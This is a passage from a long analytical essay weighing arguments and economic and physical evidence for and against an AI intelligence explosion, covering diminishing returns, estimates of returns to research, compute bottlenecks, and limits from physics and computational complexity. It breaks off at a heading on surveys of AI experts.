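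The complexity brake is most convincing for projects that depend on understanding the brain. Deep learning has depended much less on that understanding, since much of its progress came from bigger data sets and networks. But engineering problems can get harder too.

Yampolskiy had conceded much of this in 2015. He wrote that returns diminish quickly and that valuable changes follow a bell curve, becoming rarer and smaller after an early burst. The area under a bell curve is finite, so total improvement would level off, as Walsh says it might.

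### Two series

Walsh gives the example of a system in which each generation improves by half as much as the one before, and says it would never do more than double its intelligence. That is true if the system starts at level 1 and first gains 0.5, since it then goes to 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2. But Walsh doesn't state the size of the first gain. If the first gain is 1, the limit is 3.

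If intelligence starts at a level of 1, the first gain is g, and each later gain is q times the one before, with q less than 1, then the level approaches 1 + g/(1−q).

| First gain g | Ratio q | Limit | Generations to cover 90% of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 6 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 51 | 230 |

If each gain is a fixed fraction of the one before, intelligence has a ceiling, but that ceiling may be far above human level. Walsh gives no reason to expect the fraction to be 0.5 rather than 0.99.

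Yampolskiy replies that shrinking gains need not lead to a ceiling. His example is the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, which eventually passes any number you choose. He is right about the mathematics, but unbounded growth is not the same as runaway growth, and this series grows extremely slowly. It passes 5 at the 83rd term, 10 at the 12,367th and 20 only after about 272 million terms. To go from level 5 to level 10 in one year and to level 20 in the next, a system that improved in this way would need about 12,300 generations in the first year and 272 million in the second.

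Yampolskiy also suggests that a better system might make more valuable discoveries, so that returns would not shrink. He considers this "just as possible" as diminishing returns, but gives no evidence that the two are equally likely.

### How long does each generation take?

Both series give the gain per generation but not how long each generation takes, which can matter more than the size of the gains. In Chalmers's argument, 49 generations that each improve by a constant 10 per cent multiply intelligence by more than a hundred. If the first generation takes a year and each one takes a fifth longer than the last, all 49 will take nearly 38,000 years, but if each takes a fifth less time, they will take less than five.

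Time matters for Walsh's kind of series too. With a first gain of 0.5 and a ratio of 0.9, the system needs 22 generations to get most of the way to its limit of 6. That takes about three weeks at one generation a day, or 44 years at one every two years. Whether growth will run away depends on how the rate of improvement changes over time.

### A growth model

Economists usually measure progress in AI software by its *efficiency*, which is higher the less computation a system needs to reach a given level of performance. If a new program does as well as the old one with half the computation, efficiency has doubled. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, adapt a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Write A for software efficiency and R for research effort. Leaving out a constant,

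dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

The exponent λ is usually below 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each time efficiency doubles, the growth rate a team of fixed size can achieve falls by about 29 per cent.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of hardware. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Replacing R with A and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is proportional to

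A^(λ−β)

The outcome depends on the *returns to research*, r = λ/β. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises as the software improves, so growth is faster than exponential. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, it is slower than exponential. We can also read r as the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

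| λ | β | r | Each doubling, compared with the last | First ten doublings | Next ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | About 7% less time | 3.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Same time | 5 years | 5 years |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | About 7% more time | 7 years | 14 years |

Ideas get harder to find at the same rate in all three rows, yet growth slows only in the last. Diminishing returns are therefore not enough for Walsh's argument. He needs ideas to get harder to find faster than the growing workforce of machines can make up for. Even then, the ten doublings that make software about a thousand times as efficient take only seven years in the slowest row. In the fastest row, the model predicts infinite efficiency after about seven and a half years, so it must become inaccurate before then.

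Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that explosive growth in efficiency implies explosive growth in the number of AI systems the hardware can run. It implies explosive growth in their intelligence only if we also assume that intelligence keeps rising without limit as training becomes more effective.

### Thorstad and the overfished pond

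Thorstad makes a fuller case than Walsh for diminishing returns. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, American regulators approved over forty new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research, but by the 2000s they approved less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 per cent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

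His main example is the computer chip. He cites a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law continued through those years only because companies put far more labour and money into research.

Thorstad uses this history against both Chalmers and Bostrom. Chalmers had supported the proportionality thesis by observing that a relatively small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person was enough to separate designing a computer from designing nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single moment at the very beginning of a field, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, so it can't show that the thesis would hold over many generations of machines. Bostrom had based his hyperbolic example on the assumption that computers had doubled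 in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, but Bloom's figures show that the effort was not constant.

Thorstad admits that research has slowed partly because people find it hard to master a growing body of knowledge, which machines do well. But he argues that the main cause is that the remaining problems are harder once the easy discoveries have been made, and this would slow machines too.

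These are good reasons to think that β is greater than zero, but they don't show that r is less than 1. Chips suggest the opposite. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. Research productivity fell eighteen-fold, so research effort had to double about four times to keep up that pace. The ratio of these doublings, r, is about 5. If chips had been able to do their own research, and nothing else had held them back, their progress would have accelerated. Chips can't do research, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars, so this isn't a forecast, but it shows that research productivity can fall a long way without bringing r below 1.

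Thorstad warns that even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large when compounded over many cycles of self-improvement. But in the growth model, the automated workforce compounds too. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, include diminishing returns in their model and ask which effect is stronger. Thorstad himself notes that other defenders of the singularity do the same.

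### Estimates of the returns to research

Eth and Davidson, of the research organization Forethought, consider what would happen if AI systems could do all AI research and hardware then stopped improving. They first estimate how fast software has become more efficient. For image recognition, the computation needed to run a system at a fixed level of performance halved about every 15 months between 2012 and 2017. Language models have improved faster. The computation needed to train them to a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months. According to an informal analysis, the cost of running them has halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021.

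The 8-month figure leaves out improvements made after the main training, such as better prompting, and the 3.6-month figure includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins, so Eth and Davidson settle on about six months. This is unusually fast for software. In a study of algorithms of all kinds, close to half of the types showed almost no gain in efficiency on large problems over several decades, which gives Walsh some support. But about a quarter doubled in efficiency in less than a year on average.

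To estimate r, researchers divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson conclude that efficiency has probably grown faster, so the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. As a measure of research effort, staff numbers at the leading companies have recently doubled in a little under ten months. If efficiency doubles in six months, r is about 1.6; if it takes eight months, r is about 1.2, and if it takes twelve, about 0.8.

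The most recent estimate comes from Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Tadepalli, who works at the AI policy research organization GovAI, compares his result with earlier estimates. The lowest comes from a 2024 study of computer chess by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho. Ho and Parker Whitfill made two more for the research group Epoch AI in 2025. Tadepalli also includes Davidson and Houlden (2025), *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, which builds on the work of Eth and Davidson.

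| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

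Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges span 1. The estimates are also not independent, so the six rows in the table are weaker evidence than six separate measurements would be. Davidson and Houlden say that both their paper and Eth and Davidson's draw heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024.

Estimates of r that count only staff as research effort may also be too high, because they leave out the computing power used for experiments, which has grown quickly too. Some of the past gains in efficiency may have come from that extra computing power, and they would be harder to repeat on fixed hardware. But Eth and Davidson point out that efficiency doesn't cover everything that improves. New abilities have done much more to make AI useful than more efficient versions of old ones, and no one has a good way to count them.

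### More researchers or better ones?

Tadepalli doubts that a single number is enough. The basic model implies that a large enough group of first-year computer-science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and Tadepalli finds this implausible.

He therefore divides progress into efficiency and capability. *Efficiency* is how much research a given amount of computing power produces on tasks that AI can already do. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. An explosion requires returns above 1 on both. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do will delay the rest. If only capability improves, a fixed number of chips must cover more and more tasks.

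The limit set by the remaining human tasks depends on how well other work can substitute for them. If it can't substitute at all, AI that does 90 per cent of the tasks can speed up research at most tenfold, as in Amdahl's law. Under Tadepalli's central estimate of substitutability, the maximum is about 370-fold, though reaching it would take unlimited computing power.

Tadepalli measures capability with data from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Tadepalli combines the growth of this length with an estimate of how research work is divided between short and long tasks. He finds that each doubling of the length automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. This assumes that a task's length is a good measure of its difficulty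 for AI. The agents' failed NeurIPS papers give some reason to doubt that.

Tadepalli's central estimate of returns is 3.45 for capability, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency. When he drew values for the uncertain inputs 200,000 times, both returns were above 1 in 49 per cent of the draws. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier obstacle, since it had the lower returns in 80 per cent of the draws.

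A better measurement of how fast efficiency grows could settle much of the disagreement. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest growth produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest growth. Existing estimates of this growth differ by a factor of ten. Tadepalli's main source, based on the prices of freely available models, covers only April 2024 to November 2025, and its uncertainty range runs from 1.5-fold to nearly sevenfold a year.

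### Can researchers do without more experiments?

Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Tadepalli leaves this out of his model but says it may be one of the biggest obstacles. Whitfill and Wu study how far thinking can substitute for computing power in AI research. More or better researchers might design experiments more carefully, or learn the same thing from smaller ones. But at some point they may have to run a large experiment to find out whether an idea works.

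Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. When σ is above 1, one input can largely replace the other, while below 1, a shortage of either holds back the whole project. Suppose thinking and computing power start out equally important, and the number of researchers rises a hundredfold while computing power stays the same. Total research effort rises about thirtyfold if σ is 2 and tenfold if σ is 1. If σ is 0.5, it doesn't quite double, and no number of researchers could more than double it.

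If σ is above 1, an explosion still requires r to exceed 1. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling and r no longer matters. Growth could then accelerate only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu think this is implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

They estimate σ from the choices of four companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. Over that period computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The amount of computing power the companies bought in response indicates how easily computing power and researchers can replace each other. In the basic version of the model, σ is 2.58, so computing power is no obstacle to an explosion.

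But leading models grew enormously over the same years. If researchers have to test their ideas on models of nearly that size, then the number of such experiments matters more than total computing power, and each experiment took more and more of it. When Whitfill and Wu account for this, they estimate σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether experiments have to be run at nearly full scale.

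The data are also thin, with only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and some of the wages come from job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research and development computing power for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. A different ratio would not change the results if it had stayed constant, but either result could be wrong if it had changed over the years.

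Eth and Davidson think there are ways round the shortage of computing power. Better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs in the past, so automated researchers might be able to run more and more of them on the same chips. Under Whitfill and Wu's second model, this might not work, because better algorithms also improve the leading AI model. If researchers need to experiment on AI models nearly as advanced as the leading one, each test still takes the same share of the hardware. The workaround is more promising for ideas that researchers can test on small AI models.

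Some improvements don't work on small models. According to Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues cite, algorithms for the main stage of training have improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the scale of leading models. So some apparent software progress has depended on larger training runs. On fixed hardware, such gains would eventually run out, no matter how many researchers looked for them.

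### Is today's feedback strong enough?

The estimates of r describe a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine that includes Whitfill and Wu, also ask whether today's feedback is already *self-sustaining*, meaning that progress would keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power. In a rough calculation from September 2026, they multiply three quantities, and the product has to exceed 1:

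1. The returns to research, which they put at about 1, because both software efficiency and research effort have roughly tripled each year.
2. The increase in research effort that comes from a more capable model.
3. The increase in capability that comes from more efficient software.

For the third quantity they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The score rises by about 6.5 points each time training computation increases by a factor of 2.7. They assume that more efficient software has the same effect as more computation. The product then exceeds 1 if each additional point on the index makes research at least 15 per cent more productive.

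They compare this with what Anthropic's staff have reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made programmers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. Compounded over 16 points, that is about 9 per cent a point. To reach 15 per cent a point, their productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold.

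Nine per cent is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and speeding up engineers does not speed up research as a whole by the same amount. In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive. Over the same 16 points, that would be a gain of only 2 to 4 per cent for each point.

But an average over 16 points is a poor guide to the latest one. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, it would be about 19 per cent a point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect has been growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had risen a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably not self-sustaining yet, but do not rule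 out that it soon will be.

This framing also avoids one of Thorstad's objections. He points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and protein folding, and infers that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Similarly, multiplying computing power by a given factor adds a fixed number of points on the Epoch index. But this pattern depends on the scale used to measure capability, as with Walsh's quibble about logarithms. Cunningham and colleagues need to know only how much a gain in efficiency speeds up the search for the next gain. A different scale would change the second and third quantities in opposite directions and leave their product the same.

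### Growth spurts

Progress might also accelerate for a while and then slow down. Cunningham and colleagues think that AI will very likely be better at improving some parts of the training process than others, and that this will probably cause "growth spurts". If training has two stages that use equal amounts of computation, and AI can improve only one of them, then even reducing that stage's computation to zero would only halve the total. Thorstad makes the same point about the separate steps of an algorithm.

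Some parts are also close to their limits. If the programs that multiply matrices on a chip already run at 50 per cent of the maximum speed, no researcher can more than double their speed. AI can work on these parts most easily because a computer can measure the result. New network designs have more room for improvement but are expensive to test. The first gains from automated research may therefore be rapid and a poor guide to later ones.

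A spurt could also be narrow. AI might become much better at mathematics, programming and designing faster algorithms, where it can check its own work, without improving as quickly at tasks that need new data from the outside world. Software efficiency could then accelerate with little effect on the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than a general acceleration, but they add that a narrow system might discover something with wider effects, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples.

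## Do physics and computational complexity cap machine intelligence?

Self-improvement has to stop somewhere, however fast it goes, because computers are physical objects and no computer can solve every problem. In his fifth argument, "limits of intelligence", Walsh suggests that intelligence may have a ceiling. In his sixth, "computational complexity", he argues that some problems are too hard even for machines that improve exponentially, and adds that this may be one of the limits meant in the fifth. Neither argument counts against a singularity unless the ceiling is low enough to prevent one.

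### Physical limits

Walsh gives three examples of physical limits. Nothing can accelerate past the speed of light, and nobody can know both the position and momentum of a particle with complete accuracy, or know for certain when a radioactive atom will decay. Any thinking machine will be subject to these laws. But he concedes that the limits for an electronic or quantum machine are likely to be much higher than the biological and chemical limits of our brains.

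Most neurons can fire no more than a few hundred times a second, while the H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). A clock cycle and the firing of a neuron are different events, so this doesn't make the chip millions of times better at thinking. The first of Walsh's limits already matters to engineers at this speed, because light travels only 16 centimetres during one cycle, and parts of a computer that are further apart can't exchange signals within a cycle.

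Energy sets another limit. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit releases heat of at least kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) puts this minimum at about 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, and the energy of one switching operation in a modern computer at about 10⁻¹⁷ joules, some 3,500 times the minimum. It estimates that the brain does about 10¹⁶ calculations a second on about 10 watts, which is 10⁻¹⁵ joules per calculation, or about 350,000 times the minimum for one bit. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) finds a similar gap between the brain and the limit, about a millionfold, but treats the comparison as qualitative because a single calculation can change many bits.

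*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) calculates that the brain's computing and communication use only 1.26 times the Landauer minimum. It assumes that the brain can do about 6 × 10¹⁸ high-precision operations a second, over 600 times the other estimate, and that each operation erases 128 bits. It also counts only 3 watts of the brain's power as computing. These three assumptions account for nearly all the difference between the two estimates. Even if they were right, the brain would only be near the limit for computing by erasing bits on 3 watts, and a machine can use more power. A 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as ten million brains at 10 watts each.

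Landauer's limit also applies only to steps that lose information. Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that a computer can in principle flip a bit with no minimum energy loss, because the old value can be worked out from the new one. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that all computations can be built from reversible steps.

Today's chips don't work that way, and they have a closer limit. Ho and colleagues estimate that chips made with today's CMOS technology could become about two hundred times as energy-efficient as those of 2023. Much of the energy goes into charging the wires between transistors, and engineers have found it hard to reduce that energy. Walsh wrote in 2016 that the number of computations per joule had doubled every 19 months since the 1950s, but according to research that Ho and colleagues cite, the doubling time lengthened to 2.7 years after 2000.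 At that pace, chips would reach the limit in about twenty years. Going further would then take more power, better software or a different kind of hardware.

Lloyd calculates the maximum speed of any computer with a mass of one kilogram. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ elementary operations a second, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. He sets E equal to mc², the energy contained in a kilogram of matter, and gets about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Spreading the energy over more components that work in parallel makes each one slower and leaves the total the same. The later paper *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* lowers the bound by taking gravity into account, and also estimates the limit for a more realistic machine that stores its bits in atomic nuclei.

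| Computer | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| One H100 chip | 10¹⁵ |
| Human brain, on one estimate | 10¹⁶ |
| One kilogram, with bits stored in atomic nuclei | 10³⁹ to 10⁴⁰ |
| One kilogram, with gravity taken into account | About 5 × 10⁴¹ to 5 × 10⁴⁷ |
| One kilogram, Lloyd's bound | 5 × 10⁵⁰ |

An "operation" can mean anything from flipping one quantum bit to multiplying two numbers, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Lloyd also warns that nobody may ever reach these limits. But even the lowest one-kilogram bound is 10²³ times the figure for the brain, which is too large a gap for differing definitions to explain.

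The physical bound is about 10²³ times the brain's level, or about 76 doublings, so a machine that started at the brain's level and doubled its speed every year would reach the bound in about 76 years. Physics rules out endless exponential growth, but it leaves room for far more than the "orders of magnitude" in Walsh's definition of a singularity. Physical bounds limit computation, but intelligence also depends on the program.

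### Dunbar's number

Walsh also suggests that intelligence may have limits of the kind that emerge from complex systems. His example is Dunbar's number, the limit on how many stable relationships a person can maintain, which Walsh puts at between 100 and 250. Primates with larger brains tend to live in larger groups, and the British anthropologist Robin Dunbar extended this pattern to humans and got 150. In The Conversation's *Dunbar's number*, he recalls finding that hunter-gatherer communities were almost exactly that size.

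The statistics are in dispute. Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed*, repeated the calculation with larger data sets and different methods. Their estimates of average human group size ranged from 16 to 109, with 95 per cent intervals that reached as low as 2 and as high as 520. They also note that the calculation gives an average, whereas an upper limit would lie near the top of the interval.

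Dunbar's defenders reject the method. *The Social Brain Hypothesis Thirty Years On* objects that multiple regression treats rival explanations as if only one could be right, and Dunbar (2024) also calls regression "the wrong method" for this kind of question. More direct evidence comes from *Structure and function in human and primate social networks*, which collects the sizes of people's social networks from Christmas-card lists, wedding invitations, telephone records and other sources. The averages range from 78 to 250, with an overall mean of about 154.

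Even if Dunbar's number is right, it is a poor model for a limit on machine intelligence. In Dunbar's theory, the limit rises with brain size, and engineers can build larger computers. *Reflecting on Dunbar's numbers* lists time, memory, motivation and cognitive ability among the constraints on people's networks, and a machine could have more time and memory. People have also worked around the limit with written laws and large organizations, which let millions of strangers cooperate.

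### An unpredictable world

Another argument for a ceiling, which Sotala attributes to Anderson and Lawrence, is that the world is too unpredictable for extra intelligence to be of much use beyond a certain point. Looking further ahead means evaluating exponentially more possibilities, and small errors in the starting data grow with time. If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, for example, halving the initial errors extends the forecast by two days, and measuring the weather a million times more accurately extends it by only about forty.

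Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think people are close to them. His evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest with questions such as whether North Korea would launch a new missile by a certain date. The best participants, called superforecasters, predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away. Some spent only a few hours a day on their forecasts, so Sotala doubts that they considered vastly more factors. He expects a machine that could handle many more factors at once to do better still.

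The contest shows that ordinary forecasters are well below the limit, but it is weaker evidence about how far a machine could surpass the best forecasters. Sotala notes that the accuracy of political forecasts falls towards chance three to five years ahead. Unpredictability is also a greater obstacle to planning a war than to improving a learning algorithm, because researchers can run the algorithm instead of predicting how it will perform years from now.

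### Problems that faster machines still can't solve

Computational complexity is the study of how much time and memory problems require. Walsh mentions several kinds of difficulty.

*Undecidable* problems are the hardest, because no program can solve every case of them, however long it runs. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose some program H could always do this. We could then write a program D that takes the code of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own code as input. D then runs for ever if the program would stop, and stops if the program would run for ever. If we give D its own code, it stops if and only if it doesn't stop. This is a contradiction, so H can't exist.

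For similar reasons, no self-improving machine could have a test that correctly determines how every possible redesign of itself would behave. But it doesn't need one. Programmers write plenty of code that they know will stop. A machine could likewise consider only redesigns it can check, or it could try redesigns out.

Other problems are solvable but take too long. One way to solve a satisfiability problem is to try every combination of "true" and "false" for its variables. With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations, so each extra variable doubles the work. Algorithms whose running time grows even faster are called *super-exponential*. One example is trying every possible order of n items, because there are n! = n × (n−1) × … × 1 orders. The table shows how much a computer a million times as fast would help.

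| Steps required | Example | Size a computer can handle | Size with a computer a million times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | Finding the largest number in a list | 1,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| n² | Comparing every pair in a list | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2ⁿ | Trying every combination of n true-or-false variables | 50 | About 70 |
| n! | Trying every order of n items | 20 | 24 |

A million is about 2²⁰, so the faster machine can handle only about 20 more variables. If computers double in speed every two years, a 2ⁿ algorithm can handle one more variable every two years. With an n! algorithm, going from 20 items to 21 takes 21 times as much work, or nearly nine years of progress, and each further item takes longer than the last. This is why Walsh writes that exponential growth is inadequate for super-exponential algorithms.

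The table describes algorithms, and a cleverer algorithm than trying everything might be faster. Complexity theorists therefore also classify the problems themselves. A problem is in the class *NP* if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and in *P* if it can quickly find one. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A problem is *NP-hard* if a quick method for it would give a quick method for everything in NP. Satisfiability is NP-hard, and so is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns home. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, though nobody has proved it. If they are different, no quick method solves every case of an NP-hard problem.

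Settling for an approximate answer doesn't always help. In one kind of satisfiability problem, every condition involves three different variables and fails for only one of their eight possible combinations of values. Setting the variables at random therefore satisfies seven in eight conditions on average. In the 1990s the computer scientist Johan Håstad proved that, unless P equals NP, no quick algorithm can guarantee a noticeably higher share, even when some solution satisfies every condition. This supports Walsh's claim that a superhuman intelligence will be unable to solve some classes of problem well, "even approximately".

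### Worst cases and ordinary cases

Walsh himself gives the main reply, which is that much of complexity theory is about the worst case, while much of AI uses heuristics, or rules of thumb, to solve problems that are intractable only in the worst case. Gwern Branwen develops this reply at length in the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*. The essay responds to the technologist Ramez Naam and the former Microsoft executive Nathan Myhrvold, but much of it also applies to Walsh.

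Branwen reports that researchers have found the shortest tour of 85,900 cities without trying every possible order, a number with more than 380,000 digits. For a tour of 1.9 million places around the world, by 2007 they had a route within 0.05 per cent of the best possible length. Satisfiability programs have done equally well. In 2012 one planning program solved a problem with almost 20 million variables in under 15 seconds, not counting the time taken to translate the problem into logic. The number of possible combinations of values for those variables has about six million digits.

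These programs succeed because practical problems usually have structure that lets the programs rule out huge numbers of possibilities at once. Other problems are hard even when they are far smaller. In randomly generated satisfiability problems with three variables in each condition, the hard ones cluster at a little over four conditions per variable. With fewer conditions, solutions are usually easy to find, and with many more, contradictions soon appear.

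Sometimes one can also avoid the hard problem. Branwen's example is the US National Security Agency, which gets round encryption by stealing keys, intercepting computers in the post and exploiting faults in software, without solving the mathematical problem that protects the message.

### Is designing intelligence one of the hard problems?

Walsh's argument works only if a machine has to solve the hard problems to improve itself, and he gives no example of such a problem. Branwen lists training neural networks among the tasks that belong to difficult complexity classes. Finding the best possible settings for a network is intractable in general, but this has not stopped AI from advancing, because developers only need good settings and can find them even for enormous networks.

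Naam tries to connect the two. In a passage Branwen quotes, he supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, so a mind twice as intelligent is four times as hard to design. He concludes that a system twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design only a system 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. Branwen replies that the system could at least copy itself.

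Naam's arithmetic is also doubtful. If the work needed to design a system grows with the square of its intelligence, and a team at level 1 builds a system at level 2, that system can do twice as much design work as the team in the same time. This is enough to build a system at level 2.83, since 2.83² is about twice 2². The new system would be 41 per cent more intelligent than the system that designed it. If every generation had the same time and hardware, the levels would approach 4, much like the bounded sums in Walsh's argument about diminishing returns. Branwen objects that a machine would not have to keep its hardware fixed. Either way, the result depends on an assumed square law, which no theorem of complexity theory establishes for intelligence.

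### People face the same limits

Complexity limits people as well as machines. Branwen quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that robots could defeat humanity without a quick method for solving every problem in NP. They would only need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that evolution gave us. Go is at least as hard as the problems in NP when the board can be any size, but machines play it far better than people do.

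A small advantage can also add up. In 2016 the chess program Komodo was rated 3358, while Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player in history, peaked at 2882. The gap implies an expected score for Komodo of about 94 per cent per game. If we ignore draws, it would win a five-game match about 99.8 per cent of the time, even though neither player can calculate chess to the end.

This is a good answer to people who think complexity will keep AI weak, and it matters for whether superhuman AI would be safe. But it doesn't refute Walsh, because a machine could have much better heuristics than ours and still improve slowly.

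### Yampolskiy's ways out

Lloyd's bound supports Yampolskiy's reply that the physical limits may be too far away to matter. Yampolskiy is also right that a machine doesn't have to solve undecidable problems to count as superintelligent, since many solvable problems exist at every level of difficulty.

His other replies are weaker. He suggests that physical constants may change, perhaps even faster than intelligence improves. He asserts that researchers have demonstrated such changes for some constants, but cites no evidence. A change would also have to be large and in the right direction to help a machine. He adds that a traveller at the speed of light would never reach the edge of the universe, because some regions move apart faster than light. But the speed limit still applies to the traveller, and the expansion puts distant matter out of reach.

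Yampolskiy also claims that other kinds of computing, such as quantum computing, avoid most of the limits of complexity. But quantum computers can't decide the halting problem. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one by storing a number for each combination of values that its quantum bits can take. With n quantum bits there are 2ⁿ of these numbers, so the simulation is extremely slow, but it eventually finishes. An ordinary computer can therefore decide any problem that a quantum computer can.

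Quantum computers would be much faster at some tasks, including factoring large numbers. But no known quantum method solves NP-hard problems quickly. The best quantum method for searching 2ⁿ possibilities without using any structure takes about 2^(n/2) steps. That doubles the number of variables a machine can handle in the same number of steps, but the work still grows exponentially.

The last of Yampolskiy's alternatives is *hypercomputation*, computation by hypothetical devices that could solve problems no Turing machine can. Designs usually require something like infinitely many steps in a finite time, or measurements of unlimited precision. Nobody has built such a device, and there is no good reason to expect anyone can.

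### How close is the nearest ceiling?

Walsh writes that there is no reason to suppose human intelligence is at or close to a limit, but equally little reason to think any limit must be far above us. The limit can be close for particular tasks. Yampolskiy gives the example of draughts, which researchers have solved completely, so no further improvement is possible. Chess programs, by contrast, kept improving for years after they passed the best human players.

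There is some evidence that the ceiling on intelligence in general is well above the human level. It would be a strange coincidence if evolution had reached the highest possible intelligence in the first species able to build computers. Our brains have to fit through the birth canal and run on the energy in our food, but computers have neither constraint. Sotala also reports Yudkowsky's observation that the human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so a large gain in ability doesn't always require an exponential increase in hardware.

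None of the limits Walsh mentions is known to stop machines near the human level. The nearest limit with a numerical estimate is that present-day chips can become at most two hundred times more efficient. This restricts how much computing can be done per joule, but not how much algorithms can improve. An undiscovered limit could still lie just above human intelligence, since nobody has a theory that predicts intelligence from operations per second. But Walsh would need evidence of such a limit to show that a singularity is improbable on these grounds, and he only raises the possibility that one exists.

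## What surveys of AI experts do and do not show

No calculation has settled whether an intelligence explosion is likely, so both sides also appeal to what AI researchers think. In his 2016 paper, Walsh wrote that "many of my colleagues" shared his forecast of superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years. He cited no survey, although Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had published one two years earlier. Walsh ran his own survey in 2017, a year after the Phoenix talk.

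### Walsh's survey

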